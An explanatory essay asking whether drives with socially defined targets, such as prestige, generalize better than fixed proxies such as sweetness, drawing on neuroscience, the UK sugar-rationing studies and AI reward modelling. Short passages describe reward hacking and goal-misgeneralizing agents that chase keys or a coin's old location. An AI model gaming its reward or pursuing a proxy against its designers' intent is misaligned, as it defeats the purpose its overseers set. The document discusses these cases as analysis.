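# Do drives aimed at socially defined targets generalize better than drives aimed at fixed proxies?

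## The question and how to judge an answer

People want many things for their own sake, and these wants differ in what triggers them. A taste for sugar responds to a chemical, which receptors on the tongue detect in both a ripe apple and a boiled sweet, whether food is scarce or plentiful. Prestige is status that others freely grant to someone for skill or usefulness, unlike dominance, which a person takes by threat. No chemical triggers the wish for prestige, and what earns it depends on who grants it. One community admires hunters and another admires theologians, and two generations later both may admire other kinds of people.

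Both wants are drives: lasting motivations that make an agent seek some kind of outcome for its own sake. The target of the sugar drive stays the same when circumstances change. The prestige drive aims at a socially defined target, meaning a goal whose content other agents set and revise through their judgements. Whether drives like the prestige drive cope better with new circumstances is partly a question about human evolution. It is also a practical question for people who train AI systems, who can base rewards on a fixed measure or on the judgements of people or other AI systems.

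We might expect drives aimed at socially defined targets to generalize better because people can update those targets as circumstances change. Our taste for sweetness evolved long before anyone refined sugar, whereas the people who grant prestige live in the present and can change their minds. But communities sometimes admire useless or harmful things, and people can misjudge whether someone has the qualities they admire.

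### Proxies, rewards and learning

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the goal of a drive or reward. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example from Hanoi, where French officials in 1902 paid a bounty for dead rats, and later for rat tails alone. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Tailless rats began to appear in the streets, perhaps because the catchers had released them to breed, and some residents began farming rats. The paper also lists sweetness as a proxy for nutrition.

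John and colleagues think it is rarely possible to reward a goal directly, without a proxy. Most goals are hard to observe, nobody can foresee every consequence of an action, and choosing consistently between options requires a single scale on which to rank them. A tongue can detect sugar, for example, but not whether a food will help the animal through the winter. However, a proxy reflects only the finite set of environments in which it took shape, while the environments it may meet later are unlimited. A fixed proxy, one whose content does not change when circumstances do, may fail in any of them. Social goals also have to be measured. The paper's analysis covers goals that rest on shifting social agreement, such as good research, which funders and universities judge by publication metrics.

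Reward, in the technical sense, is a signal. Steven Byrnes, who writes on the neuroscience of motivation, points out in *Social drives 1* (2025) that cheese is not a reward, although eating it will probably set off reward signals in a hungry mouse's brain. In reinforcement learning, such a signal shapes behaviour. An agent observes its situation, acts and receives a reward in the form of a number. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that whatever led to higher numbers becomes more likely. Because reward often comes late, many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. A mouse that has repeatedly found cheese at the end of a passage comes to value the entrance and heads for it, though no reward ever arrived there.

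This procedure doesn't determine what the reward should be. In AI an engineer supplies it, and in animals evolution explains it, as Hamidi and Deacon (2025) observe in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two nested loops. In the fast loop, an individual learns during its lifetime to earn reward. In the slow loop, natural selection changes the reward function over generations.

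*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) defines the slow loop formally. Let P be the distribution of environments, meaning how often each kind occurs. Let h be the whole life history of an agent that learns from some reward function r, and let F(h) be the fitness of that life, which for an animal means its genetic contribution to later generations. The optimal reward function is the r that gives the highest expected F(h) when environments are drawn from P. Environments outside P don't affect which r is optimal, so if P contains only savannah, the optimal r can still lead to low fitness in a supermarket.

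### What is innate and what people learn

The phrase "learned drive" is problematic here. The psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory Singh and colleagues recount, divided drives into primary ones, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and derivative ones, which gain their force through learning. In his theory, a neutral stimulus that regularly precedes food becomes rewarding in its own right. Prestige might likewise matter to people only because it has brought them food and safety.

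An acquired reward loses its pull unless the primary reward keeps following it, but curiosity persists without one. Monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles for no outside reward, children explore very soon after birth, and the chance to explore keeps its energizing effect without being paired with food again. Most psychologists concluded that curiosity is innate. An innate reward therefore need not concern a bodily need, and there could in principle be one for prestige.

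It is cleaner to treat the reward as innate and the ways of getting it as learned. In the example from Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, evolution supplied hunger, and the blogger worked out how to satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. For prestige, Byrnes proposes in *Social drives 2* an innate "Approval Reward", which fires when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels positively about us. A taste for baggy jeans or rigorous philosophy comes later, from learning what friends and idols like. Byrnes calls such learned wants "desires" and holds that the brain promptly unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward.

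If this is right, the sugar drive and the prestige drive each have an innate trigger and a learned layer that adapts within a lifetime. People learn where to find sweets just as they learn where to find admirers. The main difference is the trigger, which is a molecule for the sugar drive and another person's reaction for the prestige drive. People also learn from such reactions. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have long acted as reinforcement and punishment, and so start the spread of norms from person to person.

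There is less evidence for the social part of this account. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the reward pathways for food as relatively well characterized and those for recognition and affection as poorly understood. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes that humans genetically inherit motives specialized for social rules and offers a cultural explanation instead. If something similar is true of the drive for prestige, more of it would be learned than Byrnes proposes.

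### Judgements as rewards in AI training

Engineers have no formula for a good chatbot answer. People can say which of two answers they prefer, but asking them about every answer during training would cost too much. Engineers therefore usually train a second network, called a reward model, on a limited set of human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). The chatbot then learns by reinforcement, using the reward model's score as its reward.

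*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual model of those comparisons, in which preference depends only on the difference between two hidden scores. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities, so the comparisons can show which answer is better and by how much, but not whether either is good.

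A reward model is therefore a proxy for human judgement. If developers freeze it, it becomes a fixed proxy, even though its content came from people. They can also keep refining it with new human feedback on the improved chatbot's answers, which brings it nearer to a socially defined target. The other main option replaces the judgement with an automatic check, which computes the reward by a fixed procedure such as matching a known answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the switch from reward models to such checks as an attempt to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The checks have worked very well in mathematics, but they do not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. In all these cases, "the judge" means the person, network or checking program that supplies the approval or score.

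### The godshatter argument

At least among people who worry about AI, the standard account of how human drives relate to evolution comes from essays that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007. *Thou Art Godshatter* asks why evolution, which selects only for fitness, produced people who hardly ever think about fitness. An agent that wanted only descendants would eat because it needed food to reproduce, and would give up sweets once they became harmful.

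Yudkowsky's answer is that brains learned by reinforcement for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. Such animals could not work out that eating fat in autumn would lead to offspring in summer, so selection favoured reward signals for more immediate events that correlated with reproduction, such as tasting something sweet, finishing a nest or driving off a rival. When hominids later became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. This was a far smaller change than rebuilding their motivation around the concept of fitness, which no human held explicitly before the twentieth century. Selection on the single criterion of fitness thus gave people "a thousand shards of desire". Once contraception and cheap chocolate arrived, people could satisfy these desires without serving fitness.

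The companion essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, distinguishes an adaptation's cause, shape and consequence. A screwdriver designed for one kind of screw does not reshape itself to fit another, and a taste bud is similarly fixed. Its cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and left children. Its shape, the only one of the three present in the tongue, is a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry. Its consequence today may be overeating and fewer children.

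The godshatter essay counts social status among the shards, along with forming alliances and discovering important truths, and none of those is a simple sensory cue. Some people make a stronger version of the claim, that evolution could install only desires closely tied to the senses, so we should expect those desires to fail in new conditions.

Eli Tyre's post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024) addresses the stronger version. The marks of status vary between cultures and keep changing, yet people learn to recognize them, and some spend decades pursuing prestigious careers in settings unlike anything their ancestors knew. Tyre later narrowed the point, saying the example suggests that selection can sometimes turn an abstract concept into a long-term goal, while accepting that evolution did not make people pursue fitness and that the example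 does not show AI alignment is easy. Critics suspect that status looks like a well-chosen goal only because Tyre picked it after the fact. Whether any of this applies to trained AI is a separate dispute.

### Three tests

A drive can "work" in a new environment in more than one sense. It passes the target test if it still leads people to find and pursue its target there. The drive for sweetness passes, since people in rich countries easily find sugar. If the drive for prestige has an advantage, it must be in another sense of "work", or in how much the target's outward form can change before people lose track of it.

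A drive passes the function test if pursuing its target still secures what the drive was there for, which is descendants for evolution and the designer's intent for AI. In the formula above, this means F(h) stays high when the environment no longer comes from P. A drive passes the welfare test if the pursuit does good to the agent and to those it affects. Evolution doesn't select for welfare as such, so John and colleagues allow either fitness or wellbeing to define the goal. Sex with contraception fails the function test but can pass the welfare test, since many people are glad of it.

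AI research also has examples of drives that pass the first test and fail the second. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that had learned to collect keys and open boxes with them. In a new setting, it still collected keys competently, though most of them no longer opened anything. Langosco and colleagues, who trained that agent, also trained one to fetch a coin that always lay in the same place, as reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). When they moved the coin, the agent skilfully made its way to the old spot. It failed the target test if its target was the coin, but passed if its target was the place. The target therefore has to be specified before the environment changes, because otherwise any behaviour with some consistency will pass.

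Suppose someone spends every evening answering questions on a forum about antique radios, where nobody has met. This person works out what the members respect, learns it, and becomes the one whose answers they trust. The wish for prestige has passed the target test without the person seeing or hearing anyone. It probably fails the function test, because strangers on several continents are unlikely to provide a mate or help raise a child. The effect on welfare could be good or bad. The readers get their radios repaired, and the expert may gain friends or lose sleep and a marriage. If the expert starts posting jokes because they collect more votes, whether the drive still passes the target test depends on whether its target was the members' respect or the vote count.

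### Two ends of a scale

Fixed proxies and socially defined targets are the ends of a scale, and most real cases fall somewhere between. Approval has to reach the brain through cues such as a smile, a tone of voice or a line of text. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how a drive for approval can extend beyond its cues. The genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for a spider that someone believes is nearby. If only the sight of a spider triggered the bad signal, people would learn to close their eyes for relief. Byrnes suggests that the machinery producing the signal itself generalizes from spiders people see to spiders they believe are there. Approval would work the same way, beginning with people in the room and extending to semantically similar situations such as online interactions. That makes the prestige drive flexible, but it still depends on cues that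 people can fake.

Sensory drives are less rigid than the word "fixed" suggests. Food loses its appeal as an animal fills up, and Hamidi and Deacon treat bodily drives as limits to stay within rather than as quantities to maximize. A single bout of food poisoning can put a person off a favourite dish for years. Experience does not readily change the response to sweetness itself, so a person sickened by one dessert usually still likes sweet things. A frozen reward model is also an intermediate case, because people supplied its content but can no longer revise it.

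## Sweetness: a fixed cue in a world of cheap sugar

Von Molitor, Riedel and colleagues (2021) report in *Sweet Taste Is Complex* that human fetuses already prefer sweet compounds in the amniotic fluid, and that newborns respond to sweet solutions. Hunger, mood and learning later affect how much sugar a person wants, but babies don't have to be taught to like sweetness. This makes sweetness one of the clearest fixed proxies in human motivation, and biologists know a good deal about how it works.

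### From the tongue to the brain

People have about 5,000 taste buds, each with roughly 100 cells. Some of these cells carry the sweet receptor, a pair of joined proteins called T1R2 and T1R3, which several laboratories identified in 2001. In the main pathway that von Molitor and colleagues describe, sweetness becomes a nerve signal as follows:

1. A sugar molecule binds to the receptor, which changes shape and activates a G-protein, a molecular switch on the inside of the cell membrane.
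2. Part of the G-protein turns on an enzyme, which produces a small messenger molecule called IP3.
3. IP3 causes the cell to release calcium from its internal stores.
4. The calcium opens a channel called TRPM5. Sodium flows in and changes the cell's voltage.
5. The cell releases ATP, which stimulates the taste nerve.

The nerve carries the signal to the brain, where it activates reward pathways. Mice that lack a component of this chain respond weakly or not at all to sweet tastes. Taste cells may also detect sugar without the receptor, but the role of this second route is less certain.

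None of these five steps measures energy. The receptor responds to any molecule that fits it, including some amino acids, a few plant proteins and the artificial sweeteners. Some sweeteners bind to it far more tightly than sugar does, as Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) note in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, so a trace of one can taste as sweet as a spoonful of sugar.

Sweetness was a good guide for our ancestors because most of the sweet things they could find were ripe fruit and honey, which contain sugar that the body can burn. The drive to seek sweetness was useful only as long as it predicted usable energy and extra energy helped an animal survive and leave descendants.

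Modern conditions have weakened both links. Cheap sugar weakens the second, because most people in rich countries already get enough energy. It leaves the first intact, since refined sugar supplies plenty of energy. Tan and colleagues report that the average American consumed less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and consumes more than 100 pounds today. Artificial sweeteners break the first link, since they taste sweet but supply little or no energy.

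### When sweets came off the ration

Britain rationed sugar from January 1940 and confectionery from July 1942. On 24 April 1949, under pressure from manufacturers, officials ended confectionery rationing but kept sugar rationed. Van den Berg, von Hinke and Wang (2023) describe what followed in *Prenatal Sugar Consumption and Late-Life Human Capital and Health*. The confectionery ration had been about 3 ounces per person per week, and the industry expected consumption to settle at 4.75, but demand was 8 to 10. By late May many shops had sold out and closed, and in August the government rationed confectionery again.

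Some of those customers were probably stocking up, and fixed prices did nothing to restrain them. Still, people had plainly not learned to do without sweets after nearly seven years of scarcity.

Confectionery rationing ended for good in February 1953 and sugar rationing that September. Gracner, Boone and Gertler (2024) used the September date to study how sugar early in life affects health decades later. Their data came from the UK Biobank, which has followed about half a million volunteers since they were aged 40 to 69. The researchers sorted participants by date of birth. Someone born in October 1951 spent almost the whole time from conception to age two under sugar rationing, while someone born in December 1953 experienced it only in the womb, and someone born in 1955 not at all. People born so close together should otherwise have had similar lives, so a difference in disease between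 them might be due to early diet.

Sugar consumption nearly doubled after rationing ended. A study found that early-life rationing reduced the risk of type 2 diabetes by about 35 percent and of hypertension by about 20 percent, and delayed their onset by four and two years respectively. Longer exposure to rationing brought a larger benefit. The physician Peter Attia, who is sceptical of the causal claim, reports that diabetes risk in the study was 13 percent lower for people exposed to rationing only in the womb, 25 percent lower when exposure continued into the first year, and 36 percent lower when it continued up to age two.

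The main weakness is that nobody recorded what individual mothers and babies ate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on sugar rationing in utero and early life*, the diabetes specialist Amanda Adler pointed out that we don't know whether the children who avoided diabetes were the ones who had eaten less sugar. Total calories also rose when rationing ended, and by Attia's account sugar supplied 77 percent of the increase, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of sugar from that of eating more. Everyone in the comparison group was also born later than everyone who had lived under rationing, so any health trend that depends on birth date could look like an effect of sugar.

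Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception*, addressed this last problem using the same design. They found 20 percent less cardiovascular disease among people who had lived under rationing in the womb and for one to two years afterwards. They found no consistent pattern for cataract and osteoarthritis, which early sugar should not affect, or for heart disease in Biobank participants born outside the UK and heart problems in an American sample. These checks make a general trend a less likely explanation, but the study isn't an independent replication because its main result also comes from the Biobank. A separate English sample showed a reduction of about the same size, but the sample was small and relied on self-reported heart trouble.

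The evidence about pregnancy is weaker than the evidence about infancy. Gracner, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Life Sugar Restrictions Reduce Genetic Disparities in Adult Adiposity*, found about 30 percent less obesity in people who had lived under rationing until age two, but no significant effect of rationing in the womb alone. Van den Berg and colleagues used the 1949 episode to study pregnancy on its own, partly because many other foods also came off the ration in 1953. Adults whose mothers had been pregnant while sweets were freely available had no more diabetes or heart disease than others, and their body mass index was slightly lower, by the equivalent of about a quarter of a kilogram. But the episode was short, and a pregnancy counted as exposed if it overlapped with the episode by a single day, so the study provides little evidence about a sugary diet that lasts for years.

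In October 2026, *Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment* (Cirillo, 2026) challenged the September cutoff. It was a response to a study that had used the same design to link early rationing to lower cancer rates. Household sugar intake had already risen from about 41 to 63 grams a day before the cutoff and was about 72 grams afterwards, so most of the increase came too early. Babies' ration books included sugar and sweets, although earlier papers had assumed they didn't. Purchases of fats also rose by 12.6 percent.

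In *Reply to Cirillo*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) conceded that their cancer study had described the babies' allocations too strongly. They moved the cutoff back to June and then to March 1953 and found that the results hardly changed. They also showed that Cirillo's reported rise in fruit and vegetable purchases came from adding numbers in different units, and that these purchases had fallen slightly, but the rise in fats stood. They defended the study on the grounds that it estimated the effect of living under the rationing system, rather than of a measured dose of sugar.

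That is clearly weaker than the simple claim that sugar was responsible, although Cirillo accepts that the design can estimate a long-term association with rationing. I think the studies are fairly good evidence that life under rationing was healthier for infants, with sugar as the leading explanation.

These studies provide much less evidence about fitness, because type 2 diabetes and hypertension mostly appear after people have had their children, and none of the studies counted descendants.

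### A second sensor in the gut

The drive for sweetness seems to depend on more than a sensor on the tongue, since sweeteners don't satisfy mice as well as sugar does. Tan and colleagues gave each mouse two bottles, one with glucose and the other with the sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations that made both equally attractive. The mice drank from both at similar rates at first, but their preference shifted within 24 hours, and by 48 hours they drank almost only the sugar.

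The same thing happened in mice without a working sweet receptor and in mice without the TRPM5 channel. These mice could not taste the difference between the bottles, yet they learned to choose the sugar. Their learning must have depended on something that happened after they swallowed.

The researchers traced the signal to the intestine, where the protein SGLT1 both transports and senses glucose. The signal then travels along the vagus nerve to a group of neurons in the brainstem. Sugar delivered straight into the gut activated these neurons, but sweetener did not. When the researchers cut the vagus nerve, the response disappeared. When they silenced the neurons in some mice, those mice still chose either sweet drink over water but never came to prefer sugar to sweetener. So the immediate attraction comes from the tongue, while the preference that develops with experience comes from the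 gut.

The gut signal seems to repair the first link by steering the animal away from sweetness that brings no sugar, but it doesn't track energy either. When Tan and colleagues replaced the glucose with MDG, a similar molecule that the body cannot metabolize, the mice developed a strong preference for that too. Fructose supplies calories, but SGLT1 does not transport it, and the mice developed no preference for it. The second sensor is therefore another fixed proxy with its own errors. Those errors would have done a wild mouse little harm, since it would hardly ever find a drink full of MDG.

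Later work suggests that the gut system detects more than sugar. Li, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, found that the vagal neurons that respond to sugar also respond to fat and amino acids, while a separate group responds to fat alone. Mice also switched to fat when offered fat and sugar with equal calories, so calorie content cannot explain their choice.

Researchers disagree about how gut cells signal the presence of sugar. NIDDK's *The sweet spot* summarizes a study in which sugar made sensory cells in the gut release glutamate, whereas sweetener made them release ATP. Blocking glutamate signals reduced mice's preference for sugar. Li and colleagues found that glutamate blockers did not affect the vagus nerve's response to sugar, but blocking the receptor for cholecystokinin, a gut hormone, abolished that response. Both groups agree that the gut distinguishes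 sugar from sweetener.

This second sensor is useful to a hungry animal, but it may make matters worse for a well-fed one by strengthening its preference for the higher-energy drink. The circuit does not detect that the second link, from extra energy to descendants, has weakened.

### What sweeteners do in people

How far the mouse results apply to people is uncertain. The NIDDK summary describes experiments on miniature gut tissue grown from human as well as mouse cells, but reactions in lab-grown tissue are weak evidence of what people choose to eat. In their review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, Kowalczyk and Tworowska (2026) similarly argue that the animal studies show that sweetness and nutrients can act as separate rewards, but not that this determines what children eat.

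One worry about sweeteners is that they make people hungrier. If sweetness repeatedly arrives without energy, the brain might stop treating it as a sign of food, and people might then eat more to compensate. Kowalczyk and Tworowska found no consistent sign of this in children. The best long-term evidence comes from a substudy of the DRINK trial, which followed 203 children aged 7 to 11 who were randomly assigned to a daily sugary drink or a matching drink with sucralose and acesulfame K. Over 18 months, the two groups did not differ significantly in how full they felt after drinking. Only 146 children finished this part of the trial, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

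The children did like and want the sugary drink slightly more. A signal from the gut could explain this, but so could a difference in taste, since some sweeteners have a bitter aftertaste.

Sweeteners' measured effects on weight depend heavily on what they are compared with. When people replace sugary products with sweetened ones, trials generally find that they take in less energy or gain less weight, but this mostly shows the benefit of removing sugar. Isolating the effect of the sweetener itself requires a comparison with water or an unsweetened product. Observational studies have a further problem, because people who are already gaining weight may switch to diet drinks for that reason.

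In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against using sweeteners for long-term weight control. The recommendation is conditional because the evidence is limited, and it does not address whether sweeteners are toxic. It is consistent with the trials in which sweeteners replaced sugar, because outside a trial people may add sweetened products to what they already eat. Among 450 Chilean three-year-olds, 76 percent had consumed at least one sweetener, and those who consumed more sweeteners did not eat less sugar overall.

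Researchers also disagree about the effects of combining sucralose with carbohydrate. Kowalczyk and Tworowska describe a short experiment by Dalenberg and colleagues in which adults who consumed the two together became less sensitive to insulin and showed altered brain responses to sweet taste. Sucralose without carbohydrate did not have these effects. If the result holds, a diet drink might affect people differently with a meal than alone, and the mismatch between taste and energy would matter more than the absence of energy.

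Critics questioned the comparison and the conclusion that the sweetener was responsible. The mixture contains more carbohydrate than sucralose alone, so a difference between their effects could come from the carbohydrate itself. Testing whether sucralose contributes requires comparing the mixture with the same carbohydrate without sucralose, in enough people to detect a difference. For now, the experiment justifies studying the combination further, but it is weak evidence that sweeteners in general disrupt appetite.

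### Failure of the drive or success for the person?

The drive for sweetness passes the target test with both sugar and sweeteners, since its target is a sweet taste. The gut preference also passes if its target is the set of molecules that its sensors detect. Energy belongs under the function test because it is what the two sensors were useful for. If we treated energy as the gut preference's target instead, the mice that chose MDG would have failed the target test.

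The result there is worse, though less certain than people often assume. Sugar still supplies energy, as it did for our ancestors, but extra energy no longer does much to improve most people's chances of leaving descendants. We can't tell from the rationing studies whether today's sugar consumption reduces the number of children people have. Sweeteners fail more directly. Someone short of food who lived on diet drinks would starve, but missing those calories does no harm to someone with plenty to eat.

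Sugar has mixed effects on welfare. People enjoy it, but the rationing studies suggest that eating a lot of it in infancy can harm health half a century later. Replacing sugar with a sweetener keeps most of the pleasure and removes calories the person didn't need. On present evidence, that is a modest gain, provided the person actually eats less sugar.

So a sweetener can benefit a person even though the drive has failed, which is partly why sucralose, like ice cream, comes up in arguments about AI. It tastes sweet without supplying the energy that sweetness used to predict, and the person benefits because energy is no longer scarce. But the drive did not produce this benefit. Chemists made the substitute, and a person who chooses it for health reasons relies on knowledge that neither the tongue nor the gut supplies. The mice, which lacked that knowledge, went back to the sugar within two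 days.

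## How the wish for prestige finds its target in new settings

The sweet receptor responds to the same molecules everywhere, but what earns prestige differs from place to place. *By Reverence, Not Fear* lists hunting, shamanic knowledge, oratory and combat among the sources of prestige in small mobile societies. In the more settled communities of Melanesia, wealth can also attract followers to a "Big Man", who organizes their work and shares out the surplus. Someone who wants prestige has to learn what local people admire, and may have to learn this again after moving.

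### Why people defer to the skilled

Much research on prestige starts from an account that Henrich and Gil-White published in 2001. As *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* summarizes it, humans depend unusually heavily on learning from one another, and to learn a difficult skill they need to get close to someone who has it. An expert hunter, for example, has no particular reason to let others watch. Learners therefore offer deference (attention, respect and a readiness to go along with the expert's wishes) in exchange for access. Dominance, which rests on fear, is common among social animals, whereas Henrich and Gil-White argued that only humans have prestige.

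Learners often can't tell who is skilled, since a novice who watches two hunters for a week may just see one of them get lucky. Jiménez and Mesoudi, in *Prestige-biased social learning*, review the idea that people use a shortcut, looking at whom others already attend to. *By Reverence, Not Fear* describes an experiment in which young children were twice as likely to copy an adult whom bystanders watched as one whom bystanders ignored. Someone who wants prestige can use the same cue. A newcomer to a profession can see who gets quoted and consulted long before understanding what makes their work good.

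Prestige and dominance seem to be separate. *The Big Man Mechanism* reports that the two rankings were uncorrelated in university sports teams, where prestigious people tended to be kind and even-tempered, and teammates came to them for advice. Cheng et al. (2013) studied groups of strangers and measured rank by how much influence each person seemed to have, how much that person actually changed others' behaviour, and how much others looked at them. With these measures, researchers can find out who ranks highly in a group without knowing what its members are trying to achieve.

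It is less clear that prestige goes to the most skilled. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* reports both kinds of hierarchy in existing groups, but neither was related to knowledge of the task. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) describes models in which status depends on a person's perceived value to the group. Perceptions can be wrong, and a person can gain status by displaying confidence, for example. Usefulness may also matter more than ability. *Intelligence alone may not win you status* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which students with high test scores appeared to earn respect by solving a group coordination problem well.

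The wish for prestige aims at respect, so a confident bluffer whom everybody respects has reached the target. Mistakes about skill matter a great deal to the people who defer, but they don't count against the drive on the target test.

### An experiment on whom people copy

In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly people respond to prestige and then simulated whether natural selection would produce a response that strong.

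The experiment had 800 online participants, in groups of ten. On each trial, participants saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. The split was always 42 to 38, and people were right about 65 percent of the time. After ten trials alone, participants did 40 more in which they gave their own answer and then had to choose a group member to copy. A table showed how often others had copied each member so far, which served as the measure of prestige. It also showed how accurate each member had been over the last one, three, five or ten trials, depending on the group. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers, including the ones they copied.

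From about 20,000 of these choices, the researchers estimated how steeply influence rises with prestige. In their model, the share of prestige-based influence that goes to member i is

P_i^s / (P_1^s + P_2^s + … + P_n^s)

where P_i is the number of times others have copied that member and s is the prestige sensitivity. If s is 0, prestige makes no difference, and if s is 1, influence rises in proportion to it. The estimate was 2.76. At that value, a member with twice as much prestige as another gets nearly seven times as much of this influence. The corresponding sensitivity to accuracy was 22.35, so eight right answers out of ten attracted about 20 times as much accuracy-based influence as seven.

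People also relied more on prestige when they had less direct evidence of accuracy. Prestige counted 3.35 times as much as accuracy when they could see only one recent answer per member, but 0.40 times as much when they could see ten. This is a sensible strategy if prestige pools what the whole group has noticed, but the group needs enough information to pool. When the table showed a single answer, prestige was at best weakly related to skill, and several poor performers gained a large following.

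Morgan and colleagues simulated 2,000 individuals who differed in ability and worked in groups of 20. Each inherited a sensitivity to prestige, a sensitivity to accuracy and a relative weight for the two. An individual's fitness depended on the ability of those it copied, and fitter individuals left more offspring. After 5,000 generations, the sensitivity to prestige had settled at around 3 and the sensitivity to accuracy at around 20, close to the values in people.

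Simulated individuals always relied more on prestige than on accuracy, but people did so only when they had the least information about accuracy. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people discount prestige because in real life it can come from irrelevant things, a possibility the simulation left out.

The match in sensitivity is some evidence that selection shaped how people treat the prestigious. But participants had money at stake, and they might have arrived at similar values by working out a good strategy. The study also concerns deference to prestige rather than the wish to have it. In the simulation, an individual gained nothing when others copied it, so selection could not have favoured a desire for followers. Still, if people concentrate their deference on a few others, those few stand to gain a lot, and wanting to be among them would plausibly have benefited our ancestors, whether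 or not it still benefits people today.

### Tyre's argument from changing markers

Tyre argues that evolution gave people an abstract goal, partly by comparing the wish for status with sexual attraction. In Tyre's description, heterosexual men respond to features they can sense directly, such as unwrinkled skin, that used to indicate fertility and health, and learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive to them. If the wish for status worked the same way, we should be able to list sights and sounds that people want whether or not these bring prestige. Tyre could not write such a list. Money, technical skill, citation counts and military success all mark status in some settings, and people work for their reputations on internet forums where they never see one another's faces.

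Tyre's argument also relies on how people plan. Some people plan whole careers around prestige, whereas a curious person does interesting things but rarely makes plans to maximize curiosity, and could be curious without having the concept of curiosity. Tyre infers that the brain learns an abstract concept of status as a person grows up, and that evolution somehow connected motivation and planning to that concept.

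The original post presented this as good news for AI alignment and drew heavy criticism. Tyre later called it badly written and kept only the narrower claim that evolution can install at least some abstract goals. If so, the fact that fitness is abstract can't fully explain why people don't pursue it.

Critics of the narrower claim point out that long-term planning doesn't require a single goal. People also plan for years around having children, although they have a mixture of wishes about sex, love and family. They may likewise have several wants related to status and pursue each one intelligently.

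Byrnes makes a similar point with an invented character, Bob, who wants to sit at the popular table at lunch and dreams over dinner of becoming a film star. Bob plans for both, but he doesn't have to connect them in his mind, because a system deep in the brain could mark each imagined future as desirable. In the same way, someone could plan to eat meat one day and vegetables the next without a concept of eating that covers both.

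Tyre replies that people pursue prestige in such varied forms that an implicit concept seems more likely than a set of separate adaptations. Bob's behaviour would look much the same either way, so it can't show which explanation is right. The disagreement also makes little difference to the target test, since Tyre and Byrnes agree that people like Bob find ways to gain prestige in unfamiliar settings.

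### How genes could specify a social desire

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described on the Dwarkesh Podcast the puzzle of how evolution made people care about their standing in society. He found the desire for food that smells good easy to explain, because a smell is a chemical and genes can connect the smell sensor to the dopamine neurons. But the body has no sensor for social standing, so the brain has to work it out from many bits of information. Sutskever found it hard to see how genes could attach a reward to the result of such a complicated computation, and he knew of no good hypothesis.

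Sutskever speculated that genes might reward activity at a fixed location in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, because its regions lie in roughly the same places in most people. He also explained why this is probably false. Some children have half the brain surgically removed, and all the usual regions then end up in the remaining half. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, added that in people born blind, another sense takes over the visual area. A reward tied to a fixed location should fail in such people, yet Sutskever thinks that even people with unusual mental conditions tend to care about their social standing.

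An earlier forum essay, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, raised the same difficulty, and Byrnes proposed a solution in 2024 in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a "Steering Subsystem", the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains the innate reactions. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* attributes rewards for play and exploration, as well as for food and warmth, to this steering part.

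The cortex builds its knowledge from scratch, and Byrnes compares the result to a huge unlabeled database. Some pattern of activity in your cortex represents the news that an acquaintance finds you attractive. The steering part of the brain has to react to that pattern, but genes can't specify in advance which pattern it will be. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

His solution begins with circuits that genes can plausibly wire up. The brainstem can detect simple visual patterns such as faces, direct attention to them and raise physical arousal. Other circuits, including the amygdala, learn which patterns of activity in the cortex accompany these reactions. After enough experience, thinking about a person can trigger a weaker version of the reaction to seeing one.

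The steering part also has to detect what the other person feels. For this, Byrnes relies on the fact that "I am happy" and "you are happy" share the concept "happy". Once the brain has learned which pattern goes with its own happiness, it can respond to the same pattern when you are paying attention to somebody else. If that person seems pleased while dealing with you, you get Approval Reward. The reward is strongest when you regard the person as a friend and the encounter feels important, which is why Byrnes writes of approval from "friends and idols".

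This mechanism doesn't need a fixed location in the cortex, so it avoids the problem that ruled out Sutskever's speculation. In *I don’t think that theory [social status] explains quite as much*, Byrnes argues that no realistic genetic mechanism could make people want social status specifically. On his account, genes supply a broader reward for other people's good feelings, and this makes people want credit, follow fashions and seek prestige. Genes could not produce a wish for fitness in the same way, because nobody can observe fitness until after death.

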